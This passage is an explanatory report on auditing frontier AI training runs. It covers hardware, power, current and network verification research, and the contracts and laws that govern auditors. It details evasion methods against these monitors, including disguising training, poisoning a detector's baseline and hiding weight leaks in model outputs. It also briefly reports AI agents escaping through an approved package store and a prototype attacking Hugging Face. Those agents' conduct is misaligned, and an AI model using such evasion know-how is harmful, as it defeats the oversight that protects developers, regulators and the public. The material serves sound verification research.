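An error of two percentage points in reported utilisation changes the unexplained amount by about a quarter. A developer that achieved 40 per cent could claim 32, blame a slow network, and say that the declared run had kept all 25,000 chips busy. The health service's developer could have closed its gap this way, by logging 21.6 million chip-hours for the run and reporting 33 per cent utilisation instead of 40.

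The auditor can test such a claim by replaying a few steps and timing them. But a short replay on a few hundred chips doesn't include the delays that build up across 20,000, so the developer can still blame those delays. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's best achievable utilisation as an unsolved research problem.

A careful count in one hall does not reveal a second hall. Baker and colleagues therefore separate accounting for known data centres from showing that there are no hidden ones. The auditor of a single contract can do little to rule out hidden data centres.

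### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues consider how rival states could verify rules on AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. The third column below follows from how each layer would work.

| Layer | How it would work | Who has to be there | How ready it is |
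|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their own activity | Few people day to day, but someone may have to replace insecure chips | Probably possible to circumvent for now |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | People to install and guard the devices | Probably possible to circumvent for now |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and a trusted cluster re-runs declared work | People to install and guard the sensors | Probably possible to circumvent for now |
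| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Only the existing staff | Ready to use, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | Interviewers look for contradictions between employees | Interviewers, who needn't enter the halls | Simple and with precedents, but unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Nobody, in principle | In use already, but hard for others to check |

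Baker and colleagues judge that the first three layers need substantial research before anyone should rely on them against a determined state. The last three need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A hidden run on 5,000 chips probably takes a team of engineers, any of whom might talk, whereas a single engineer can add a folder of patient records to a training set without telling anybody.

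An auditor of a commercial contract can't call on an intelligence agency, but can ask for interviews and a protected way for staff to report problems. These measures may well be better value than sensors, at least until researchers have tested the sensors properly.

### How much work can hide behind a power meter?

Every operation uses some energy, so a meter on a chip's power supply should give an upper limit on how much computing the chip could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how loose that limit is if the operator tries to cheat.

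However, some operations take much more energy than others. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the energy used ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying 8-bit zeros to 19.5 for multiplying 32-bit numbers chosen to switch as many circuits as possible. Even if the auditor confirms that the declared job used 16-bit numbers, an operation can take from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on which numbers the chip multiplies.

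An operator can therefore run the declared job on cheap numbers and let the auditor assume expensive ones. That frees up to 1.09 picojoules per operation. A hidden operation can cost as little as 0.51, so each declared operation can provide cover for about two hidden ones. Uncertainty about the power that the chip uses when it isn't computing gives the operator some more room:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × spread in their energy cost + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

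The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the power reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most work the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed one because the chip handles 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

This is an upper bound that a real operator may not be able to reach, so Kimpson and colleagues also tried an actual attack. They ran an honest job on numbers that take more energy to process, then a dishonest one that did the same declared work on numbers that take less and used the saved energy for hidden operations. The energy totals matched, and the dishonest run hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

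The auditor can tighten the bound to 0.34 by re-running the declared work to measure its energy use, but only if she also knows the clock speed of the operator's chips. Otherwise the bound stays at about one, and no method of confirming the clock speed is ready for use. The bound falls to 0.071 if she also assumes that the hidden work uses at least as much energy as two pieces of a language model that the researchers measured. It falls to 0.059 if she also rules out the low idle power of a chip that hasn't started working. The last two reductions depend on assumptions about the cheat that may be wrong.

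Nobody has shown that the best figure, 0.059 of peak capacity, holds for the hall with 25,000 chips. If it did, it would amount to about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 146 days, nearly three quarters of what the 5,000 extra chips could have done. So even under favourable assumptions, a power meter alone would be a poor way to enforce the health service's limit on total computation.

### The rhythm of training

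A power meter may be more useful for recognising the kind of work. In a large training run, all the chips compute at once and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Chips answering users' questions have no such shared rhythm.

The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead cut the power recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measure the strength of each frequency in each piece. Their program then searches for the strongest path of frequencies from piece to piece, with a penalty for sudden jumps.

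In simulations, this method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes. It gave a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute periods without a main training run, or about three a day, so the researchers combined results over longer periods before accusing anyone. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each training step worked well. The best version of this disguise hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detection method still caught 87 per cent of such runs, with about one false accusation per thousand honest days. Most of the remaining runs would have escaped however long the auditor watched. On a small language model, this version needed 93 per cent more computation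 to reach the same quality, and another needed 267 per cent more. The extra computation might deter a developer racing a competitor, but not necessarily one that only wants to do a little extra training on patient records.

The alarm also responds to the rhythm, whatever causes it. Summarising a large batch of documents can produce a similar cycle, and so can a chip's own power controls. In the simulation, the data centre's declared main job was answering questions. In the health-service case, the declared job is training, so the alarm would sound from the first day. An auditor would need a different method to find an undeclared second run.

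### Reading the current of one chip

A sensor closer to the chip picks up more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and measured the changing current ten million times a second. Software on the chip reports similar readings, but the operator controls that software and could replay old readings while running something else.

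Researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A program trained on these recordings distinguished between training, answering questions and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. Training is recognisable mainly at the end of each step, when the chip adjusts the weights. The current briefly drops at that stage, probably because the chip has to wait for its memory.

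If the program remained 97 per cent accurate in normal use, it would still mislabel about 500 of the 17,280 five-second periods in a day on every chip. An auditor would have to combine many periods and would want to know whether the errors cluster in particular jobs.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as question answering in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the detection program on each disguise without having trained it on that one, and it still caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the four. The hardest disguise mixed ordinary answers with brief LoRA training, and the program caught 48 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model. An extra rule based on the drop in current raised detection to at least 98 per cent, but the researchers designed that rule after seeing the problem.

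Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, describes a program that learns what the declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flags anything else. In tests on one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, across five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes of training slipped in between declared answers, typically within three seconds.

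The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time. The declared work came from one tiny model with 168 million weights. A cloud company with hundreds of customers would have to declare and record far more kinds of work.

Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of their older program, and neither transferred well to Kimpson's recordings. The version trained on disguises labelled every recording of a model reading a prompt as training, while the version trained without disguises missed one hidden training run completely. Both studies used the same type of chip, so an auditor should expect at least as much trouble with a new type of chip.

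Kimpson's own method has a more serious weakness. Someone has to record the declared work on the operator's machine first, and an operator that secretly trains a model during the recording can make the alarm miss some later training. The alarm level came from 340 five-second periods. Adding 18 periods of training, or 90 seconds, was enough to make the program miss a run that trained a model alongside ordinary answers. This raised no extra false alarms, so the auditor would have had no sign of a problem. Testing the program with plain training wouldn't have revealed it either, because the program still caught that.

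The auditor therefore has to control the machine while she makes the first recording. If she arrives after the run has started, she can't be sure that the "normal" current she measures comes from the declared work, much as inspectors can't learn what a genuine warhead looks like from a fake one. She should also record on several days, because in a small trial, checks against a reference from one session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days.

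### A gate on the network

The closest equivalent of the gate at Votkinsk is a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that hashes all the traffic in both directions. The auditor receives only the hashes. She can later pick some and ask the developer for the data behind them, and a separate secure facility can check whether the declared work produced that data without showing it to her.

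Checking 3,200 randomly chosen hashes gives a 96 per cent chance of catching a developer that misreports one record in a thousand, by the same sampling formula used for bolts. The developer has to store everything that might be checked.

Hashing alone isn't enough, because an operator can hide messages in unused parts of each packet's address labels or in the timing of the packets. The device therefore overwrites the unused parts and sends packets on a fixed schedule. Some labels need random numbers, which either side could misuse if it chose them alone. So each side first commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them.

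Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Glass splitters divide the light in the fibre, so the developer can monitor everything sent to the auditor and confirm that it is only hashes. The auditor can monitor the other stages in the same way.

What remains is a message hidden in the AI model's own answers. A replay has to allow small differences, and an operator can use them to send about 0.1 bits of secret information per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second:

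200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40,000,000 bits per second

At that rate, a terabyte of weights would leak in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the operator controls all the answers. Cankaya and colleagues hope that exactly repeatable calculations will close most of this gap. By comparison, faking hardware failures to send messages would leak only about one kilobit a day.

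The device would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out, but it would not stop anyone from doing the work. For the health service, the incoming traffic may matter more. If the device had been running from the start, it would have produced a complete list of hashes for everything that came in by cable, and some of those would have to be hashes of patient records. The list would help check the promise that no other data went in, but it wouldn't cover files already on the machines or a disk that an employee carried in.

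### What inspectors can see in the racks

The sensors and taps only work if somebody has made sure the operator can't bypass them. This is the best reason to send people into the building. The next section covers whether they have a right to enter.

| Check | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | How many chip-hours the hall had available | What the chips did, and whether there is another hall |
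| Serial numbers | Whether these are the chips on the list | Whether someone altered a chip inside |
| Seals | Whether anyone opened a cabinet since the last visit | What the software inside did |
| Cabling | Whether every known power and network line passes a meter or tap | Radio links, and misuse of permitted lines |

An inspector can count the chips by walking along the rows, provided that she sees every room and knows how many chips are in each server. To check the number per server, she needs to open some of them. As with the bolts, if 1 per cent of the chips are wrong, checking 298 serial numbers picked at random gives her a 95 per cent chance of finding a wrong one. She should read the numbers from the hardware, since the operator could make software display any number.

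A genuine serial number doesn't prove that the chip is unmodified. A survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues found that no single technique for verifying chip manufacturing gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Some alterations change only the chemistry of a few transistors. Two rival governments can't ignore this risk, though an auditor of a commercial contract probably can.

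A count is also accurate only for the day of the visit. The operator could bring in another thousand chips a week later, or move sealed ones, so inspectors use numbered seals and compare them at the next visit. Seals are also a simple way to show that the 5,000 spare chips went unused. If the developer doesn't need them, an inspector can have them disconnected and seal their cabinets. This is much more convincing than trying to prove from power readings that they sat idle for 146 days.

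An inspector can't tell by looking at the racks whether the machines are training a model or answering questions, or whether they are processing patient records or medical textbooks, because the lights and fans will look much the same. Tracing the cables can also give her false reassurance. OpenAI's agents escaped through an approved store of software packages, so tracing every wire would have revealed nothing unusual.

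### From one chip to a working hall

None of the new measurement results comes from a large data centre in normal use.

| Work | What the researchers tested | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on hidden work, by Kimpson and colleagues | A100 chips, measured one at a time with the chips' own energy counters | An outside meter, different clock speeds and many chips together |
| Rhythm of training, by Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building power, with the cost of some disguises measured on one A100 | Any recording from a real facility |
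| Types of work, by Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | Other chips and more inventive disguises |
| Declared work only, by Kimpson | One H200 and one very small model | Many declared jobs, and a cheat who adapts |
| Network gate, by Cankaya and colleagues | A design, with a software simulation at 39 megabits a second | A physical device, on links over 2,000 times faster |

Measuring many chips together could work better or worse than measuring one. The rhythm of training changed the power draw of a single A100 by only about 0.4 per cent, but it should be stronger across thousands of chips because they pause together. However, a large building's cooling equipment and power supplies smooth out or distort the signal, and the operator can choose how to spread hidden work across the chips. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend their limit to a whole facility.

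A convincing trial would need a working data hall with thousands of chips, several customers and the usual breakdowns. One team would run hidden jobs at times unknown to the auditors. This team should know how the detectors work and have time to adapt its disguises, as a real cheat would. Some hidden jobs would have to run alongside declared training, because that is the situation the health service faces and existing tests provide little evidence about it.

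If the auditors caught 59 out of 59 independent hidden jobs, they could be 95 per cent confident of catching at least 95 per cent of similar ones. To show with the same confidence that false alarms come less than once a month, the hall would have to run honest work for about three months without a false alarm.

The trial should report the smallest hidden job the auditors could find, as well as how often they found one. Detecting 5,000 extra chips at work helps enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a few chips running for a weekend may be enough to train a finished model further on stolen records. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their network device in a few months, so at least that part of the trial doesn't have to wait for a treaty.

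## Who may enter, what they may see and who pays them

The health service's auditor has no contract with the cloud company, so the company's guards can turn her away. They have a fair reason to, because the building also holds the machines of other customers, perhaps including a bank or a rival AI developer, and the company has promised all of them that no stranger will go near their data. A company with ten thousand customers also couldn't run its halls properly if each sent an auditor. This is the main objection to source inspection in a rented data centre, and banks ran into it before AI developers did because they moved important systems onto the same clouds while their supervisors still expected to be able to check those systems.

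### Entry rights in EU financial law

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. If a computing supplier supports a critical or important function, such as a bank's payments, the contract must give the bank, its supervisor and any auditor the bank appoints "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may copy important documents on the premises, and the supplier must cooperate.

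If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance instead. For example, a cloud supplier might bring the logs for the bank's own machines to a meeting room, so that the auditor never enters the shared hall. This is enough for many questions, but the auditor sees only what the supplier chose to bring.

Several banks that use the same supplier can also send one team, which the rules call a pooled audit. Forty banks then need one visit instead of forty, and the supplier has to trust far fewer people with its secrets. But the team will mostly examine what the banks have in common, such as door locks and backup systems, and is unlikely to spend time on one customer's missing chip-hours.

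A bank may also use certificates and audit reports, including SOC 2 reports, but for critical functions the detailed rules don't let it rely on them alone over time. The bank must check that each report is current and covers the systems it uses, and it must keep the right to do its own audit. These requirements are stricter than the usual practice of filing the report and waiting for the next one.

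The EU's three financial supervisory authorities can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial sector. One of them becomes its lead overseer and may enter its business premises and seal rooms or records. The overseer normally gives notice, but need not in an emergency or if notice would defeat the purpose of the visit. A supplier that refuses to cooperate risks a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer's conclusions are only recommendations, but if the supplier ignores them, a bank's own supervisor can, as a last resort, make the bank suspend or stop its use of the service.

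On 18 November 2025 the authorities designated the first 19 critical suppliers. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as Equinix and Digital Realty, which rent out space in data centres. So supervisors can inspect both the owner of a building and the cloud company inside it. A year later, the list is still only limited evidence of what their inspections achieve.

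The health service can't use DORA because it isn't a financial firm. Even a bank's rights under DORA might not cover the training run, because they apply to the services the bank depends on, such as the machines that run the model today. The developer may have trained the model months earlier in a different data hall. A buyer who wants an auditor to enter that hall probably has to get the right of entry written into the developer's cloud contract before the training run starts.

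### Showing evidence without giving it away

An auditor admitted to a facility may still not be allowed to see much. In its proposal for training-run assessments, Apollo Research distinguished information that is valuable only in bulk, such as chains of thought, from secrets that can be stated in a sentence.

A cap on how much data the auditor may take out of the building protects large files, such as model weights, but not short secrets. At ten megabytes a week, which is over 3,000 pages of text, she would need about 1,900 years to remove a terabyte of weights. A 200-character secret would fit into a single week's allowance 50,000 times, and she could also memorize it.

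Non-disclosure agreements can protect a secret short enough to say in one sentence, but it is hard to trace who leaked it, so it helps to tell fewer people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict agreement. Apollo Research has a similar rule for its own staff, and does not let anyone with a financial interest in a company take part in evaluating it.

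Another precaution is having auditors work on the developer's machines. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to test its system for monitoring AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Despite these restrictions, they found several weaknesses that OpenAI had missed.

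The terms for publication were tighter. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The developer reveals the least if it runs the evaluator's tests itself and returns the results. But then the evaluator can't be sure that the developer tested the right checkpoint or returned every answer. She could reduce this risk by asking to repeat a few randomly chosen tests in person. Similarly, an auditor searching for patient records could run her search program on the developer's machines and take away only the number of matches.

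Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The Hugging Face investigation is a reason for caution. Its three investigators had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, complaining that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators could check that output against the original transcripts, which an auditor who receives only a summary couldn't do.

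### Paying the auditor in Gujarat

An auditor with full access can still write a false report if her income depends on it. The best evidence on this is an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

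The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants, randomly putting 233 under new rules for two years while the other 240 kept the old system. Under the regulator's scheme, each of the 233 plants had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then did "back-checks", returning to some plants without the auditor to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

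Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors made them up instead of taking measurements.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, who had the most to lose from an accurate report.

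The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or the back-checks. Copying only the payment rule may not produce the full effect. Smoke is also easy to measure again, but no repeat measurement can settle a disagreement between two evaluators about whether a model is scheming. The lesson therefore applies best to facts that a second person can measure, such as the number of chips in a hall or the hash of a checkpoint.

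Choosing plants at random can make inspections less effective. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, describes an experiment that doubled the rate of government inspections for some plants in Gujarat and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, probably because the regulator's inspectors already had a good idea of where the worst plants were, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators. So there is a good case for choosing the auditor at random, but a weaker one for choosing what she inspects entirely at random.

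### How much notice to give

Drug regulators have some evidence on whether inspectors should announce their visits. The US Food and Drug Administration usually arrives unannounced at American factories, but for years it gave foreign ones notice, sometimes as much as 12 weeks. In a trial in India from 2014 to 2015, its inspectors came with little or no notice. Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the rate of the agency's most serious finding rose by almost 60 per cent.

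The change was so large that notice probably had some effect, but this was not a randomised experiment. The agency may have picked plants it already suspected, and it also stopped letting companies arrange the inspectors' travel, which made it harder for them to work out who was coming. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would make more unannounced visits abroad, noting that it found serious problems more than twice as often in foreign plants as in American ones, even though the foreign plants had been warned. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of notice, because the foreign plants may be worse to begin with.

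Advance notice matters most for things that staff can change before the inspector arrives. With twelve weeks' notice, a drug company can repaint a room and fill in missing logs. In a data centre, an engineer can delete a folder in seconds, so even an hour's notice may be too long, but removing 5,000 chips without leaving signs would take much longer. Notice does little harm if the developer has already handed over hashes of its logs and checkpoints, because it can't then change them without being detected, although it can still claim to have lost them.

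### The pledges of September 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company for weeks or months, so she doesn't need to give notice of each visit. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise and spoke of "employee-like access".

Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who could observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. This is close to the training-run assessments that Apollo wanted, but the evaluators would also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic admits that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators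 should see or how they should report it.

On the same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and keep editorial control. AI companies should not own them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
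- Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, their access and their terms. Companies may remove sensitive details from reports, but only through a process with a time limit.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding should survive such conclusions.
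- Evaluators should get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including physical spaces and private conversations with staff, except for data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

Many of the signatories run or work for organisations that do evaluations, so they would benefit from these conditions. The conditions are still sensible, and the first two respond to the same worry that led to the experiment in Gujarat.

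Accenture doesn't seem to meet the first condition. It has had a joint business group with Anthropic since a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also pays for the work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, though it thinks the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That could pay for much more thorough work than a nonprofit can afford, but it gives Accenture a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

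Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people know enough to do this work, and many of them have worked together, so a strict rule against personal ties might leave few evaluators.

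### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo, METR, Transluce (which studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (which tries to explain what happens inside a model when it computes an answer).

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
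| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are good enough | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inside of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's contract has the broadest scope. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI has agreed to give the team selected checkpoints, training data and records of what engineers changed during training. These materials cover all three tiers of Apollo's original proposal, which was only an idea on its website in July.

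But Apollo can use them only for the models, periods and questions the two sides have agreed on. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable. That limit may be hard to enforce, because an assessor who hasn't seen a document can't easily judge why the company withheld it.

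Assessors face further conditions when they talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches them, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may report any refusal to confirm.

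This rule would make it hard to use the kind of evidence that came out about the Boeing door plug, where a manager's note and an entry in a tracking system mattered more than the official record. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to talk to people who aren't on the approved list.

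Employees may also keep quiet for fear of being fired. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, their former colleagues may now hesitate to speak to an assessor.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December with a few models and many old transcripts. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's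 board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious restriction. If Transluce found a dangerous tendency in an unreleased prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. That is true, but an outsider who can read checkpoints and training data under these terms will learn far more than one who gets four days with a finished model. The contracts fall short mainly when compared with Altman's promise. Thezvi notes that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce does hope to study in 2027 how test results affect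 release decisions.

These arrangements reduce the payment problem seen in Gujarat, although the audited company still chooses its auditor. Transluce doesn't need OpenAI's money, but it needs OpenAI's invitation for the larger assessment they plan for early 2027. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also published the areas it wants assessors to cover and the principles it wants them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication. Allowing that time is reasonable when a report describes a security hole. It would be better if somebody other than the audited company wrote the rest of the list.

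### How sure an audit can make you

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers of an audit can tell how far to trust it. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can mainly judge one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

| Level | Position in January 2026 | What it would offer |
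|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of existing practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier developers | Findings that still depend heavily on the company's information |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | More confidential material, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible, technically or organisationally | Fewer assumptions than AAL-2 |
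| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible, technically or organisationally | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that matters |

OpenAI's pilots seem to fall between the first two levels. The assessors get much more confidential material than most earlier evaluators did, but each looks at a small part of the company, and OpenAI decides what they see. For the health service, an audit available today could make the developer's promise about patient records more believable, but it couldn't rule out that a determined developer had hidden a dataset.

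Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. This suits AI better than a certificate with a fixed expiry date, since a developer can retrain a model the day after the auditor leaves. They recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and an official body to supervise auditors. They also suggest that governments make audits a condition of buying AI, with stricter terms for health and defence. A national health service could do this without waiting for a new law. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would sell or carry out the audits, so they have an interest in recommending more of them, but they are open about how much they can't yet do.

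### Duties to be audited

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR, their pledges include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so a company can pick a friendly auditor, or none, without breaking the law. It has still had some effect. OpenAI says the embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

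California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, which puts some pressure on them to use evaluators but doesn't require it. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't define the term, so developers have room to argue over how much access to give.

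An audit requirement can also fail because of how legislators write it. A 2021 New York City law requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias. According to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 published audits. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. With a new AI audit law, it therefore helps to check first who decides which models it covers, and then who picks the auditor.

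### The operator of the data centre

Almost all of these AI arrangements bind the developer. Even the most generous gives an assessor only the access a senior employee has. An OpenAI engineer can read the logs of a training run in Abilene, but the site runs on Oracle's cloud, so an assessor with the same access would probably still need Oracle's consent to read the site's meters or count its chips.

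The White House accord has the same gap. Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft provide computing to leading developers but are not on NPR's list of signatories. Among the signatories, Google and Meta run large data centres, and SpaceX rents one to Anthropic. But the companies promised an auditor for their safety practices, and that audit needn't cover how tenants used the chips.

DORA covers the operators, and its overseers can already enter the premises of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Oracle's cloud businesses. But they inspect whether European banks could keep working after a failure or an attack. They have no mandate to ask what an AI developer did with 3.6 million chip-hours, even if its machines are in the same building.

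## Matching each claim to a check: nuclear practice and an AI training contract

No single check would cover all the promises the health service could ask of its developer. A seal on a cabinet can show that some chips stayed switched off, but it won't reveal a patient record in the training data. Some quality engineers therefore list the properties a product must have and choose a check for each, rather than look for one best place to inspect. The check may be a visit to the plant, a test on delivery or a document.

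With this approach, a buyer can send an inspector to watch a weld, measure the pipe's length herself when it arrives, and look up the steel's batch number on a certificate. She avoids paying for visits to check what she could measure herself, and doesn't rely on a signature for something only an eyewitness could know. But she has to work out what evidence would show each property before the work starts. American nuclear rules are probably the most developed example.

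### Criterion VII

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets eighteen quality criteria for nuclear plants in Appendix B to Part 50 of its regulations. Criterion VII covers purchased goods and services. A company that builds or runs a reactor must make sure that what it buys matches the purchase documents, even if a subcontractor made it. Its measures must include the following, "as appropriate":

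- evaluating suppliers before choosing one
- obtaining evidence of quality from the supplier
- inspecting at the supplier's premises
- examining the product on delivery

The NRC's matching rule for storing spent fuel, *Control of purchased material, equipment, and services*, has the same list. Criterion VII also requires the documents showing that an item meets its requirements to be at the plant before anyone installs or uses it. Appendix B now also covers applicants under Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, a copy of the text from August 2026.

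The words "as appropriate" let the buyer choose a check that suits the part, but a buyer who doesn't want to send an inspector can also use them to argue that a certificate is enough.

### An ordinary relay in a safety system

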